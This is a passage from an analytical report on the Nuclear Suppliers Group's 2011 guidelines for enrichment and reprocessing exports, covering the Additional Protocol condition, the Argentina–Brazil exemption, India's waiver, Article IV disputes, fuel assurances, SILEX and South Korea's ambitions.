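Pretorius links this objection to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. South Africa and Belarus were its only members in the NSG, and South Africa had to be able to justify its NSG decisions to the movement's other members. Egypt was a particular concern because the proposed condition would have excluded it. It was in good standing with the IAEA but would not accept a protocol, or any other new non-proliferation commitment, until Israel's nuclear weapons programme received international attention.

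As a general principle, the claim that a voluntary agreement cannot become a condition of sale is weak. Suppliers attach many conditions that the NPT does not impose, such as physical protection standards, and a country that dislikes them can decline to buy. In a letter of March 2011, Carlson also pointed out that the right to nuclear technology depends on peaceful use, which he thought only the protocol could establish. South Africa's point has more force against a group that contains nearly all the sellers, because if every supplier requires a protocol, a country that wants to import the technology has no real choice about signing one.

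For most of the negotiations, Brazil and Argentina shared the blame for the delay with South Africa. Their 2008 bargain left South Africa isolated, and Pretorius thinks the country then changed strategy. Minty told her in an interview on 31 May 2011 that South Africa objected to the exception for Argentina and Brazil, not to the protocol itself. South Africa thought it hypocritical to demand a protocol from all other states without nuclear weapons while exempting two of the group's own members.

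This was a better argument, because it was based on equal treatment and did not depend on any view of the protocol. It was also convenient, because South Africa could now accept a condition it had opposed, provided that the text made the exemption less obvious.

### Why the condition moved out of the list

The adopted text moves the protocol from the six criteria in 6(a) to a separate instruction to suppliers, which opens with a promise of "special efforts in support of effective implementation of IAEA safeguards". The move helped several governments. South Africa could tell other developing countries that a protocol was not on the list of requirements for buyers. Members that valued the protocol still had the words "only when". The change also made it easier to accommodate ABACC, because suppliers could describe it as supporting IAEA safeguards without calling it equal to the protocol.

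Hibbs thought the main difference was that the clean text obliged recipients to have a protocol, while the final rules direct suppliers to require one. That describes the wording fairly, but it makes little practical difference. Neither text could bind a buyer outside the group, and under both, a supplier that wants to follow the guidelines has to check the buyer's agreements with the IAEA and refuse the sale if they fall short.

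More importantly, the members changed the exception itself, removing the phrase about achieving "the same objective" and adding "pending this". Argentina and Brazil therefore no longer have to show that ABACC serves the protocol's purpose, which it plainly doesn't, but "pending this" suggests that their exemption is temporary.

### What does "pending this" require?

On 28 June 2011, four days after the plenary ended, ABACC published its interpretation in *Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) recognizes the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative criterion* (2011). It quoted a note in which Brazil's foreign ministry called the Quadripartite Agreement "an alternative criterion to the Additional Protocol" and said it expected the decision to give Brazil greater access to nuclear technology. On this reading, Brazil has already met the condition.

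According to Pretorius, who cites Arms Control Today, the United States took the clause to mean that the group "would continue to review the situation" on adherence to the protocol. Viski goes further and concludes that Argentina and Brazil could receive transfers now but "would be expected to eventually implement" a protocol.

Jonas and colleagues take a position between Brazil's and Viski's. They conclude that ABACC satisfies 6(c) because mutual inspections give more confidence than ordinary comprehensive safeguards, and because both countries already had the technology and a clean record under the agreement. But they deny that the members considered ABACC as strong as a protocol. They read "pending this" as "an expression of hope" that the two countries will eventually conclude protocols, or at least adopt a protocol's most important parts.

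The wording counts against Brazil's reading. The clean text had a plain "or" between the protocol and a regional arrangement, the normal way to write an alternative. The members changed this to "or, pending this", and the added words serve no purpose unless a protocol is supposed to follow. A country that has ruled out signing a protocol is not, in the ordinary sense, waiting for one to come into force.

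The text also requires less than Viski's reading suggests. It sets no deadline, and a country does not have to sign a protocol, start negotiating one or promise to do so. Brazil made no formal commitment when it accepted the rules, according to Hibbs, and officials from many supplier states agreed that it would not need a protocol to receive the technology. The American reading describes a sensible policy, but 6(c) contains no procedure for reviewing adherence. Jonas and colleagues suggest that adopting parts of the protocol might be enough, but the text asks for a protocol "based on the Model Additional Protocol".

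On the best reading, Argentina and Brazil qualify for as long as suppliers are willing to treat the protocol as pending. One supplier could sell either country an enrichment plant, another could refuse because the wait had gone on too long, and both could say they had followed 6(c). Hibbs described a middle course, in which a supplier signs a contract but delivers nothing until a protocol is in force.

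### Could other countries use the exception?

The word "including" is also ambiguous. A country with ordinary comprehensive safeguards and no protocol, such as Saudi Arabia, could argue that it too qualifies if a regional arrangement is only one example of "appropriate safeguards agreements", but not if the arrangement is a necessary part of them.

The grammar allows both readings, but the narrower one makes more sense. Paragraph 4 of the guidelines already requires comprehensive safeguards for almost every nuclear export to a state without nuclear weapons. If the same safeguards were enough under 6(c), mentioning a protocol would add only the hope of getting one later. Jonas and colleagues also reject the idea that any comprehensive safeguards agreement is sufficient, and say the joint inspections were what persuaded the group.

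A country might instead create its own regional arrangement. During the negotiations, the analyst Jeffrey Lewis reported a draft that recognised only arrangements concluded before a particular year, which would have limited the exception to ABACC and Euratom. The members removed the date. Pretorius therefore argues that South Africa and Egypt could in theory set up a similar system, and that the IAEA Board's approval might make transfers possible.

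A supplier would have good reason to be more cautious about a new arrangement than about ABACC. By 2011, ABACC had been inspecting plants for almost two decades in two countries that already knew how to enrich uranium. A new inspectorate would have no such record, and its member countries might be acquiring the technology for the first time. Jonas and colleagues noted in 2012 that nobody had called for another arrangement of this kind.

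### Where Argentina and Brazil stand now

At Noordwijk, Brazil also agreed to continue discussions on eventually making the protocol a condition for all nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons. Those discussions have not produced a rule. The group's description of itself, as circulated by the IAEA in May 2026, still lists comprehensive safeguards as the general condition.

Most countries have meanwhile accepted the higher standard. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024, or 73% of those without nuclear weapons. Another 47, including Argentina and Brazil, had only the safeguards agreement. Brazil has continued to defend its position. At a 2019 NPT meeting, it argued that ABACC is a substitute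 for the protocol, according to the Japanese disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace. Argentina has been less explicit, and its reluctance may still depend on Brazil's.

This has not made either country an outsider in the group. The group held its 2023 plenary in Buenos Aires and its 2024 plenary in Rio de Janeiro, and Argentina took the chair for 2025–26. The group decides by consensus, so either government could block an attempt to delete "pending this" or to give it a deadline.

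## Are the rules fair to countries outside the group?

Argentina and Brazil won an exception because the group could not adopt the rules without their consent. The roughly 140 NPT parties outside the group had no vote on the conditions that now govern what they can buy. Many say the suppliers are withholding what Article IV of the treaty promises. India, which never joined the treaty, complains that the suppliers took back something they had already granted.

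### The complaint from treaty members

At the 2026 review conference, the Non-Aligned Movement claimed that every state has a "sovereign right to develop the full national fuel cycle for peaceful purposes" (*Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia*, 2026). It also objected to "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes", which plainly include the NSG.

In a second statement on the same day, the Non-Aligned Movement made a more precise legal claim. It called comprehensive safeguards "the universal standard for verification" and said that any further limit on transfers to a country that has them is "inconsistent with the letter and spirit of the Treaty". If that is right, suppliers may not ask for an Additional Protocol, and most of the other conditions in paragraph 6 are also improper.

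Iran goes further in *Non-proliferation in all its aspects* (2012), which describes the group as an "exclusive and non-transparent club". Iran's *The inalienable right to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy* (2024) asserts that Article IV covers enrichment and reprocessing, and that no party should lose any of its rights "based on allegations of non-compliance". If suppliers accepted that last demand, they would have to give up the safeguards criterion, because they would have to keep selling to a country while the IAEA Board investigated it.

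Countries with clean records make this argument, as does Iran, which has an obvious interest in it. When the United States asked Jordan to renounce enrichment and reprocessing as the UAE had done, the head of Jordan's atomic energy commission, Khaled Toukan, replied, "Why should we give up our rights?" McGoldrick, who quotes Toukan, also notes that several parties to the treaty think Article IV implicitly entitles any member in good standing to its own fuel cycle.

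### What Article IV supports

Britain answered the critics at the 2026 conference by saying that the NPT "does not confer a standalone right to uranium enrichment or spent fuel reprocessing", according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, 2026). *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026), by a former US State Department official, argues that Article IV does not oblige anyone to supply a particular technology, and that the negotiators deliberately left it unspecific. Several countries proposed amendments that would have added rights to fuel-cycle technology and duties to supply fuel, but the negotiators did not adopt them. The United States also told the other governments that the promise to facilitate exchange would not override suppliers' own laws, including their export controls.

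The first paragraph of Article IV begins, "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right". This rules out reading the treaty to mean that a country gave up its right to civil nuclear energy by joining. But a supplier can refuse a sale without interpreting the treaty, so the paragraph gives much more protection to a country that builds its own enrichment plant than to a country that wants to buy one.

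The critics have a stronger case on building a plant than the British statement suggests. Goodman records that the United States told the other negotiators, and later its own Senate, that the treaty did not prohibit enrichment under safeguards. Iran was therefore right to say in 2026 that the treaty sets no numerical ceiling on enrichment. But Iran was defending enrichment to 60%, which has few civil uses, and the right to enrich still depends on complying with the ban on making weapons.

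The second paragraph helps buyers more. The exchange it promises includes equipment, so a supplier can't meet its duty just by sharing scientific papers. But the parties have a right to "participate in" the exchange, not a right to any particular item. That wording and the failed amendments make the suppliers' reading the better one, so no country can demand a centrifuge plant from a particular seller.

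The claim that suppliers may not require anything beyond comprehensive safeguards is weaker still. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids parties to export nuclear equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states without safeguards, but it does not oblige them to sell when safeguards are in place. Article I also forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help any other country make a bomb, which gives them a reason under the treaty to consider more than the buyer's safeguards agreement. Germany and the Netherlands, which help oversee Urenco, cannot rely on that argument, because Article I binds only nuclear-weapon states.

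The suppliers' case is weaker when they act together, because a country that fails their shared conditions then has almost no lawful supplier left, which is hard to describe as facilitating exchange. Suppliers reply that common controls give them the confidence to trade. Goodman points out that nuclear power spread from six countries in 1968 to more than 30 today. Over roughly the same period, the IAEA's annual spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million to $156 million, about 50% more than growth in prices, population and membership would explain. These figures are good evidence that export controls haven't choked off nuclear energy in general, but they have little bearing on enrichment and reprocessing, the technologies in dispute.

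Past review conferences have not settled the matter. In 2010 the parties agreed to "eliminate in this regard any undue constraints inconsistent with the Treaty", but did not agree which constraints those were. The document they adopted also supports the suppliers' case. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), delivered on behalf of the group's chair, cites the document's Action 36, which encourages countries to draw on multilaterally negotiated guidelines when they write their own export controls.

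In 2026 Canada objected to the draft outcome document's call to eliminate "undue constraints", because it thought the wording implied that export controls were among them. China sided with the critics and asked for the removal of "excessive and unreasonable restrictions". China's position is awkward because, as a member of the group, it let the 2011 rules pass when it could have blocked them.

Cameroon made the more practical proposal that any measure limiting the Article IV right "must be justified under the provision of the treaty" and be reviewed periodically by the parties. Review conferences decide by consensus, so they would probably never agree to reject a control. But having to give reasons would burden the suppliers little and would answer part of the complaint about secrecy. For now, the group's members review their own rules. Tropepi reports that in 2024 they endorsed a five-year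 review of enrichment technology and commercial practices, which concluded that paragraph 7(c) needed no changes.

### India's exemption

In September 2008, the group exempted India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards at the request of the United States and other major suppliers. India kept its weapons and military plants, and members could sell nuclear goods to the civil plants it placed under IAEA inspection.

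*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) limits the exemption, allowing these sales "provided that transfers of sensitive exports remain subject to paragraphs 6 and 7". Those paragraphs still had their loose pre-2011 wording, so a member could still sell India an enrichment or reprocessing plant for civil use. In *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), India's foreign minister announced that the country could now resume "full civil nuclear cooperation".

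In 2011 the members made NPT membership the first criterion in paragraph 6. Anil Kakodkar, a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission who had helped to negotiate the nuclear deal, called the decision a betrayal in NDTV's *Clean waiver* (2011). The day after the plenary ended, the journalist Siddharth Varadarajan pointed out in The Hindu that the group had granted India the exemption in return for commitments (*NSG ends India's 'clean' waiver*, 2011). Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had told parliament in 2006 that India would put its civil plants under safeguards only after other countries had lifted all their restrictions, and the members had now reimposed one of them.

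Hibbs says this version of events is wrong. The exemption expressly kept sensitive exports under paragraphs 6 and 7, and members told India at the time that they intended to tighten those paragraphs.

The exemption's wording supports Hibbs's reading. It cites Revision 9 of the guidelines when it lifts the safeguards requirement, but it gives no revision number in the clause on sensitive exports. Another condition in the same sentence as that clause requires sales to satisfy the guidelines "as revised". That phrase could mean only the revisions made up to 2008, but if the members had wanted to freeze paragraphs 6 and 7 for India's benefit, they could easily have named the revision. India had no promise that the rules would stay the same, but it had a fair political complaint, because it had accepted inspections that it could not easily reverse, and three years later the suppliers reduced what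 it got in return.

Some Indian critics blamed their own government. Chellaney (2011), in *India's Nuclear Charade Unravels*, called the clean waiver a "myth" that Singh's government had created to save face. There had been warnings. Hibbs quotes two senior American officials who told the US Senate in November 2005, "We do not intend to provide enrichment or reprocessing technology to India". He adds that France had ruled out such sales before the negotiations ended and that Russia was unlikely to make them.

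Varadarajan also argued that the members had designed the NPT criterion to target India, since the requirement for full-scope safeguards already excluded the other countries outside the treaty. The criterion did single out India in effect, but it probably didn't originate for that purpose, because France had proposed NPT membership as a condition in 2004, before the United States and India began negotiating their deal. By 2011, however, every member knew whom the condition would exclude, and according to Hibbs many were unwilling to delete or qualify it.

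### Could India qualify?

India fails other criteria besides treaty membership. It has no comprehensive safeguards agreement, because its military plants are not open to inspection, and Hibbs thinks its Additional Protocol may not count because it departs from the IAEA's model. India could not fix these problems without giving up its arsenal. Its first nuclear test came after the treaty's cut-off date, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons.

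India's foreign minister, S. M. Krishna, told parliament in 2011 that there was "no question" of that. But he also said, in *Suo Moto Statement in Lok Sabha By S. M. Krishna*, that India already had "full mastery of the entire nuclear fuel cycle" and that foreign technology would be "only an additionality". If so, the new criterion hurt India's status more than its capability. India's government had presented the 2008 exemption as acceptance into the nuclear order on equal terms, and the criterion showed that the suppliers still treated India differently.

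Treaty members have the opposite complaint about India. In its 2012 paper, Iran argued that the exemption made staying outside the NPT more advantageous than joining as a non-nuclear-weapon state. In 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement again demanded a complete ban on nuclear transfers to countries outside the treaty with uninspected plants. This is one of the critics' best arguments, because India can import reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons, whereas a country that gave up weapons and joined the treaty needs comprehensive safeguards to buy the same things. The NPT criterion at least gives treaty members an advantage in the most sensitive trade, so the suppliers could not have satisfied India without strengthening treaty members' grievance.

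India has also tried to join the group. President Obama endorsed the idea in November 2010, and the United States circulated a paper at the 2011 plenary on how it might be done. The main obstacle, according to Arms Control Association's *NSG Still Mulling Indian Membership*, is a key membership criterion that a country belong to the NPT or to a treaty creating a nuclear-weapon-free zone. World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016) reports that members considered India's bid at the 2016 Seoul plenary but decided only to keep discussing countries outside the NPT. India blamed China for the outcome. Pakistan has applied too, and Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, found both applications still pending. India was still seeking membership in January 2026, according to the Indian research centre CAPSS (2026).

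Membership would not give India access to enrichment or reprocessing technology. Hibbs pointed out in 2011 that India would have to write the guidelines into its own law, including the criterion it fails. But as a member, India could block any further tightening of the rules, which worried several governments.

### Is the group a commercial cartel?

The world's four main commercial enrichers are Urenco, Russia's Rosatom, France's Orano and China's CNNC, and their home governments all helped write the rules. A country that cannot buy its own plant will probably buy enrichment from one of these companies. Suppliers have also been open about commerce from the start. In 1971 a group of them, the Zangger Committee, began meeting to agree how to apply the NPT's export rules. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) records that the committee wanted to do so "on a basis of fair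 commercial competition", which meant fairness between sellers.

Scholars have used the idea of a cartel descriptively, to explain how supplier agreements work. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Eliza Gheorghe (2019) starts from competition among suppliers. A buyer can play competing suppliers off against one another, and a supplier can offer sensitive technology to win the order. A supplier that insists on strict terms loses the business, and the technology spreads anyway. More suppliers make the problem worse unless they agree on common terms and keep to them. Gheorghe argues that great powers are the ones that try to impose such restraint, and that they do it best when one power dominates and worst when several rivals compete.

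Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, apply a similar idea to the NPT. They explain the treaty as collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union, which both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and could do so more effectively by restraining their own allies as well as their opponents. On this account, the treaty depended heavily on superpower pressure, and Article IV's promise of technology explains less of its success than diplomats usually claim.

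Neither theory requires the suppliers to be protecting their profits. A commercial cartel raises its members' income at the buyers' expense, but if nuclear suppliers' restraint prevents a country from getting a bomb, that country's neighbours also benefit, whether or not they belong to the group. The burden falls mainly on the countries that go without the technology, including some that would never have misused it.

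The rules give mixed evidence about motive. The criteria in paragraph 6 admit Canada, a would-be competitor, and exclude Iran and India, which are no great threat to Urenco's business. Suppliers that mainly wanted to protect their sales would have tried to keep likely competitors out. The black-box rule looks more like commercial protection because it hinders new centrifuge makers, though enrichment companies would guard their designs even without a guideline.

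This also means the established enrichers gave up very little in 2011, so their support for the rules is weak evidence that they put security first. France's decision in the 1970s to cancel a reprocessing plant for Pakistan is better evidence, because it meant giving up a sale. The companies cared about the outcome in 2011. Areva's director of strategy suggested McGoldrick's study of the rules to Harvard researchers, and the company helped to fund it. The study discusses the cartel complaint frankly, but a sceptical government outside the group could reasonably point to Areva's funding.

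Both motives were probably at work, and for an established enricher they usually support the same policy. A country that goes without the technology loses as much whichever motive was stronger, so suppliers have reason to offer it something in return even if their concern about weapons is sincere.

### What buyers get instead

The main offer is a secure supply of fuel. In 2010 the IAEA Board approved a reserve of low-enriched uranium that the agency would own. The reserve is in Kazakhstan, has operated since 2019, and holds 90 tonnes, enough to refuel one large power reactor for about three years. Governments and a private American foundation paid for it.

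A country can buy from the IAEA's reserve if politics or another exceptional event has interrupted its supply and it cannot find uranium elsewhere. It must have comprehensive safeguards. The IAEA must also have found no diversion of the country's declared material, and its Board must not be considering a safeguards issue about the country. The country pays the market price and does not need to have an Additional Protocol or renounce enrichment.

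The last point matters because President Bush's 2004 offer had promised reliable fuel only to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. In 2009, while the IAEA was still debating the bank, the Non-Aligned Movement insisted that no such scheme should discourage countries "from developing or expanding their capabilities" in the fuel cycle. The bank's terms meet that demand, at least formally. Even so, the movement again called for "caution" about fuel assurances in 2026, perhaps because it suspects that suppliers will cite the bank as a reason to refuse technology.

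The bank has practical limits too. It stores uranium hexafluoride, but a reactor needs fuel assemblies made to fit it, often by the company that built the reactor. A country in a dispute with that company could buy the uranium and still have no fuel to load into its reactor. The bank is also in landlocked Kazakhstan, so the IAEA has had to arrange transit through Russia and China.

Russia keeps a separate reserve of 120 tonnes of uranium at Angarsk in Siberia, under a 2010 agreement with the IAEA. The agency decides which countries qualify, and they do not have to give up any fuel-cycle rights. But the uranium is on Russian territory, so this reserve is least reassuring to a country that fears a dispute with Russia.

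A country can also buy a share in someone else's plant. Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia each took 10% of Russia's International Uranium Enrichment Centre, also at Angarsk. Shareholders get assured access to enrichment but not to the technology, and the machines stay in Russia. A minority share can give little protection. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine stopped buying Russian nuclear fuel, and its stake in the centre did not help it find a replacement.

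In the 1970s, Iran bought an indirect stake of about 10% in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment plant, and lent $1 billion towards its construction. Iran's revolutionary government cancelled the arrangement, then entered a long dispute with France over the loan and the uranium, and never received any uranium. Iranian officials have cited the episode ever since as proof that Iran needs its own plant. Iran's initial cancellation weakens that argument, but the episode does show that a shareholder can lose access to its fuel when governments are in dispute.

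These offers suit a country that has only a few reactors and mainly wants electricity. It can buy its fuel on the market, and the IAEA's fuel bank insures it against a rare interruption. A share in a foreign plant can add some profit. None of this gives a country the prestige of mastering the technology or the chance to build an industry around it, which is what Canada wanted when it opposed the black box. If Jordan built a power reactor, it could use the bank and keep its claim under Article IV, so it would lose nothing by accepting the offer. In most years, though, the bank would provide only what Jordan could already buy on the market.

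## Which transfers have the rules governed, and have they slowed proliferation?

Few countries have had to choose between these offers and a plant of their own, because hardly any have openly tried to buy a plant. In 2011 McGoldrick listed six sets of recent, legal transfers of enrichment or reprocessing technology by members of the group. All went to countries that already had such technology, and in five of the six the recipient was also a nuclear-weapon state. The 2011 rules cover only exports to states without nuclear weapons, so they would not have applied to most of these transfers even if they had been in force.

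### The transfers on record

| Transfer | Recipient | How the 2011 rules bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Urenco centrifuges for Eunice, New Mexico | United States | Outside paragraphs 6 and 7, though supplied as a black box |
| ETC centrifuges for the Georges Besse II plant | France | Exports to France are outside, but 7(d) covers ETC's supply chain in Germany and the Netherlands |
| ETC centrifuges for French-owned plants in Idaho (never built) and Tennessee (planned) | United States | Outside, with black-box terms set by a separate agreement |
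| Russian centrifuges for Hanzhong and Lanzhou | China | Outside, though supplied as a black box |
| Australia's SILEX laser process | United States | Outside so far, but 7(c) bears on later exports of plants |
| French and American reprocessing technology | Japan | Paragraph 6 would apply to a new transfer, but paragraph 7 would not |

Georges Besse II replaced a gaseous diffusion plant that used far more electricity. France had enriched uranium for decades and already had nuclear weapons, so the centrifuges gave it cheaper fuel and no new military option. Areva then planned to use the same machines at Eagle Rock in Idaho. It obtained a US licence in 2011 but never built the plant. Its successor, Orano, now wants to build an enrichment plant in Tennessee, and the NRC has published a draft environmental study for it.

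ETC's operations in Germany and the Netherlands are probably the only enrichment trade to which paragraph 7 has regularly applied. Neither country has nuclear weapons, and making centrifuges involves shipping parts between them. The members accommodated this existing business in paragraph 7(d), where they recognised that enrichment "may involve supply chains" and permitted the transfers, subject to the other guidelines.

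Japan is the only recipient on McGoldrick's list without nuclear weapons. France supplied much of the technology for Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy also worked with Japan on reprocessing fuel from reactors cooled by liquid metal. American law sets tough conditions for exporting "sensitive nuclear technology", but the department decided that this work did not fall into that category because Japan already had extensive reprocessing technology. France used the same argument to reconcile its sales with its promise not to export reprocessing plants.

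That promise dates from December 1976, when France announced it would authorise no more such contracts until further notice. West Germany followed in June 1977. The practice of not selling to newcomers is therefore more than 30 years older than the 2011 rules. Viski found that, since the group was formed, no member had completed a transfer to a state without the capability.

Brazil complicates Viski's finding. West Germany went ahead with its 1975 contract and supplied Brazil with a process that separates isotopes by forcing gas through curved nozzles. The process used too much power to be commercially useful, and Brazil's navy developed the centrifuges that the country relies on today. Viski's finding holds for countries that acquired a working capability from a member, but West Germany did deliver enrichment technology.

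Russia also came close to selling Iran a centrifuge plant. In 1995 the US government learned that Victor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, had secretly agreed to the deal. The United States objected, and Russia promised to limit its cooperation to the Bushehr power reactor while it was being built. According to McGoldrick, Russian organisations kept helping Iranian research centres, including with sensitive technology. In 2000 the United States reportedly intervened again, over lasers suitable for enrichment. Russia was an NSG member throughout and had already agreed to exercise restraint, but American pressure seems to have done more to stop the plant than the guideline did.

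### What China did with its Russian plants

Russia supplied China with four centrifuge plants under black-box conditions, all agreed before 2011. *China to operate two more large enrichment plants* (Zhang, 2026) puts the combined capacity of the three at Hanzhong at 1.0 million SWU a year and the capacity of the one at Lanzhou at 0.5 million. China has since added much more capacity with its own machines. The existing plants at Hanzhong, Lanzhou and Emeishan have a combined capacity of about 11 million SWU a year, roughly 14% of it from the Russian-supplied plants. Two more Chinese-built plants should raise the total to about 14.4 million by 2027, enough for some 110 gigawatts of reactors.

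China's case shows the limits of a black box when the buyer has its own industry. Withholding the Russian designs did not keep China dependent on Russian centrifuges, and China is now one of the main commercial enrichers. This does not show that China copied the Russian machines, since it had enriched uranium for weapons since the 1960s and had its own scientists and factories. A country with no such industry would presumably find it harder to do the same, and paragraph 7 mainly concerns buyers of that kind.

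### SILEX and the rule for new technology

The Australian company Silex Systems developed the SILEX process, which enriches uranium with lasers instead of centrifuges. A laser tuned to a precise wavelength adds energy to molecules containing one uranium isotope and leaves the others largely unaffected. The excited molecules then behave differently, so they can be separated from the rest. Silex licensed the process to an American venture, Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), under a 1999 agreement between the Australian and US governments.

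GLE's laser enrichment technology is now close to commercial use. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (1 December 2026) reported that the US regulator had authorised GLE to build and operate a plant at Paducah, Kentucky. The plant would recover usable uranium from depleted uranium that the US government stores nearby. The licence allows up to 6 million SWU a year, more than Eunice produces today, and Silex expects the product to contain up to 8% uranium-235. GLE still has to make its final investment decision. The licence is weak evidence that the plant will open, because GLE obtained one in 2012 for a laser plant in North Carolina that it never built.

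SILEX counts as a new technology under 7(c), since GLE started its first test loop in 2009, after the cut-off date. GLE also looks like a "cooperative enrichment enterprise", because its owners, Silex and Canada's Cameco, come from two countries. They bought out General Electric and Hitachi in 2021.

The partners' extra freedom under 7(c) ends before they deploy a prototype. World Nuclear News reports that GLE has completed a large-scale demonstration and validated the technology at level 6 of the nine-level readiness scale, which generally means that a prototype or pilot system has worked in realistic conditions. Such a demonstration very likely meets the members' definition of a prototype. If GLE wanted to export a plant to a state without nuclear weapons, the black-box rule in 7(b) should therefore already apply, even though no commercial plant exists yet.

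The clause seems to set the limit at a sensible point, but nobody has yet tested whether a supplier would respect it. The technology has moved from a country without nuclear weapons to one that has them, and the rules do not restrict transfers in that direction. A sale to Canada would test that. Cameco has signed a long-term contract for enrichment from GLE, and Canada once resisted the black box.

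Even then, GLE might avoid the black-box rule, because Cameco, a partner, could use the exemption in 7(d). American secrecy law would probably be the stronger barrier, because the US government classifies sensitive details of the process. Under either rule, Silex's engineers in Australia would keep the knowledge they already have.

The main risk from SILEX may be that other governments develop laser enrichment themselves, rather than that suppliers export it. McGoldrick names laser plants alongside centrifuge plants as hard to detect, and World Nuclear News notes that laser enrichment may need less energy than existing methods, which would make a secret plant even harder to find. If the Paducah plant succeeds, other governments will learn that the approach works on a commercial scale, which could encourage them to fund their own research. Paragraph 7 would not cover that research, because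 it applies only to what suppliers transfer.

### South Korea asks for support

South Korea could become the kind of customer that the 2011 rules anticipate. It has a large fleet of power reactors, imports the enriched uranium for them, and is short of space for spent fuel. Its 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States allows it to enrich uranium covered by the agreement to below 20%, but only with written American consent. It also needs consent for reprocessing.

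President Lee Jae-myung's government pressed for more freedom to enrich and reprocess in 2025. In a joint fact sheet that November, the United States agreed to support a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, consistent with the 2015 agreement and subject to American law. This was a large change from 2008, when American diplomats urged Seoul to accept a rule that would have counted its 1992 promise against it. But the fact sheet did not transfer technology or give the consent that the 2015 agreement requires.

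South Korea should easily meet most of the criteria in paragraph 6. It is a member of the group and a party to the NPT, and its Additional Protocol has been in force since 2004. That year it disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers and, in the 1980s, separated a little plutonium. The IAEA Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. Old reports do not count indefinitely, so this episode should no longer disqualify the country. A supplier could still weigh it, along with the 1992 declaration, under 6(b).

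How far the rules would matter depends on how South Korea went about it:

- If it developed its own centrifuges, paragraphs 6 and 7 would not apply, because no supplier would be exporting anything. The 2015 agreement would be the main constraint.
- If it bought foreign centrifuges, the seller should supply them as a black box. This would be the first known sale of its kind to a newcomer since the members wrote the rule.
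- If it formed a joint enterprise with a foreign enricher, it could learn more under 7(d) than it would as a customer.

Buying a share in an enrichment plant abroad would raise fewer difficulties for South Korea than building its own. In August 2025, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power and the trading company POSCO International signed a memorandum with the American enricher Centrus about investing in its Ohio plant. The investment would help secure fuel without putting centrifuges in South Korea, but it would not help South Korea manage its spent fuel.

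In the November 2025 fact sheet, the United States also gave South Korea approval to build nuclear-powered submarines. Fuelling a submarine is a military use, though not an explosive one, so a supplier would need to know under 6(b) that an enrichment plant would serve only civil reactors, and neighbouring governments would want to know this too.

### The five-yearly reviews

Reviews of the enrichment arrangements were due in 2013, 2018 and 2023. There is clear public evidence of only one. It left 7(c) unchanged, and members endorsed it in 2024, a year late.

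The group's other publications give little sign of the reviews. *2013 Public statement Prague* (2013) announces a change to paragraph 3(a), on physical protection. *Public Statement* (2018) reaffirms the importance of keeping the guidelines up to date but mentions no review of enrichment. *NSG Part 1 & 2 Control Lists Updated* (July 2023) announces changes to the group's lists of controlled goods. Even the group's account of its history, revised in 2026, omits the 2024 review, though it records that members finished reviewing a document on government assurances that year.

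The members keep their meetings confidential, so they may have held the earlier reviews in private. Any such reviews left the special arrangements for enrichment unchanged, since they are the same in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011, 2016 and 2023 texts. The members may have been satisfied with the text, or they may not have wanted to reopen a compromise that had taken seven years, but outsiders cannot tell which.

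Leaving the wording of 7(c) alone was defensible, because GLE was approaching the prototype stage in 2024 and the existing clause already brought later exports under the black-box rule. The members face a harder question about whether a laser plant can be a black box at all if its operators have to tend the lasers constantly. If it cannot, a supplier under 7(b) would have to choose between refusing the sale and giving away more than the rule is meant to allow. The group has published nothing on this.

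### Does outside help make a bomb more likely?

The case for restricting sales assumes that countries that receive help are more likely to build weapons. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig tested this in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), using data from the second half of the twentieth century. He recorded which states without nuclear weapons had received "sensitive nuclear assistance" from other states, meaning help with designing a bomb, supplies of weapon-grade material, or help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants. After allowing for other influences, such as a country's industrial capacity and the threats it faced, he found that countries that had received this assistance were significantly more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

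The proposed explanation is plausible, because a country that receives a design can skip years of failed experiments, and foreign engineers can teach what drawings leave out. The result also fits several well-known cases. The Soviet Union helped China in the 1950s, France helped Israel build its reactor and reprocessing plant at Dimona, and China later helped Pakistan.

Those three cases are also the main weakness of the evidence, because so few countries have built nuclear weapons that reclassifying one or two could change a statistical estimate a good deal. Japan and Brazil received sensitive assistance but did not build weapons, while India and South Africa built them without help on a comparable scale.

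Cause and effect are hard to separate as well. Governments that want a bomb look for help, so a recipient may already have been more likely to build one. Statistical controls for threats and wealth only partly correct for this, because a leader's intentions are usually secret. Suppliers also choose whom to help. In related work, Kroenig found that they tend to help their enemies' enemies, which often have strong reasons to want a bomb.

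The definition of assistance matters most for judging the 2011 rules. China is widely reported to have given Pakistan a bomb design and highly enriched uranium as well as help with its plants, so the statistics combine the effect of an enrichment plant with the effect of much more direct help. None of the three successful recipients was in the NPT or had comprehensive safeguards when it received the help, so all three would have failed paragraph 6. Kroenig's findings are good evidence for refusing countries like these, but much weaker evidence about selling a black-boxed plant, under inspection, to a country like South Korea.

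### Can countries manage without it?

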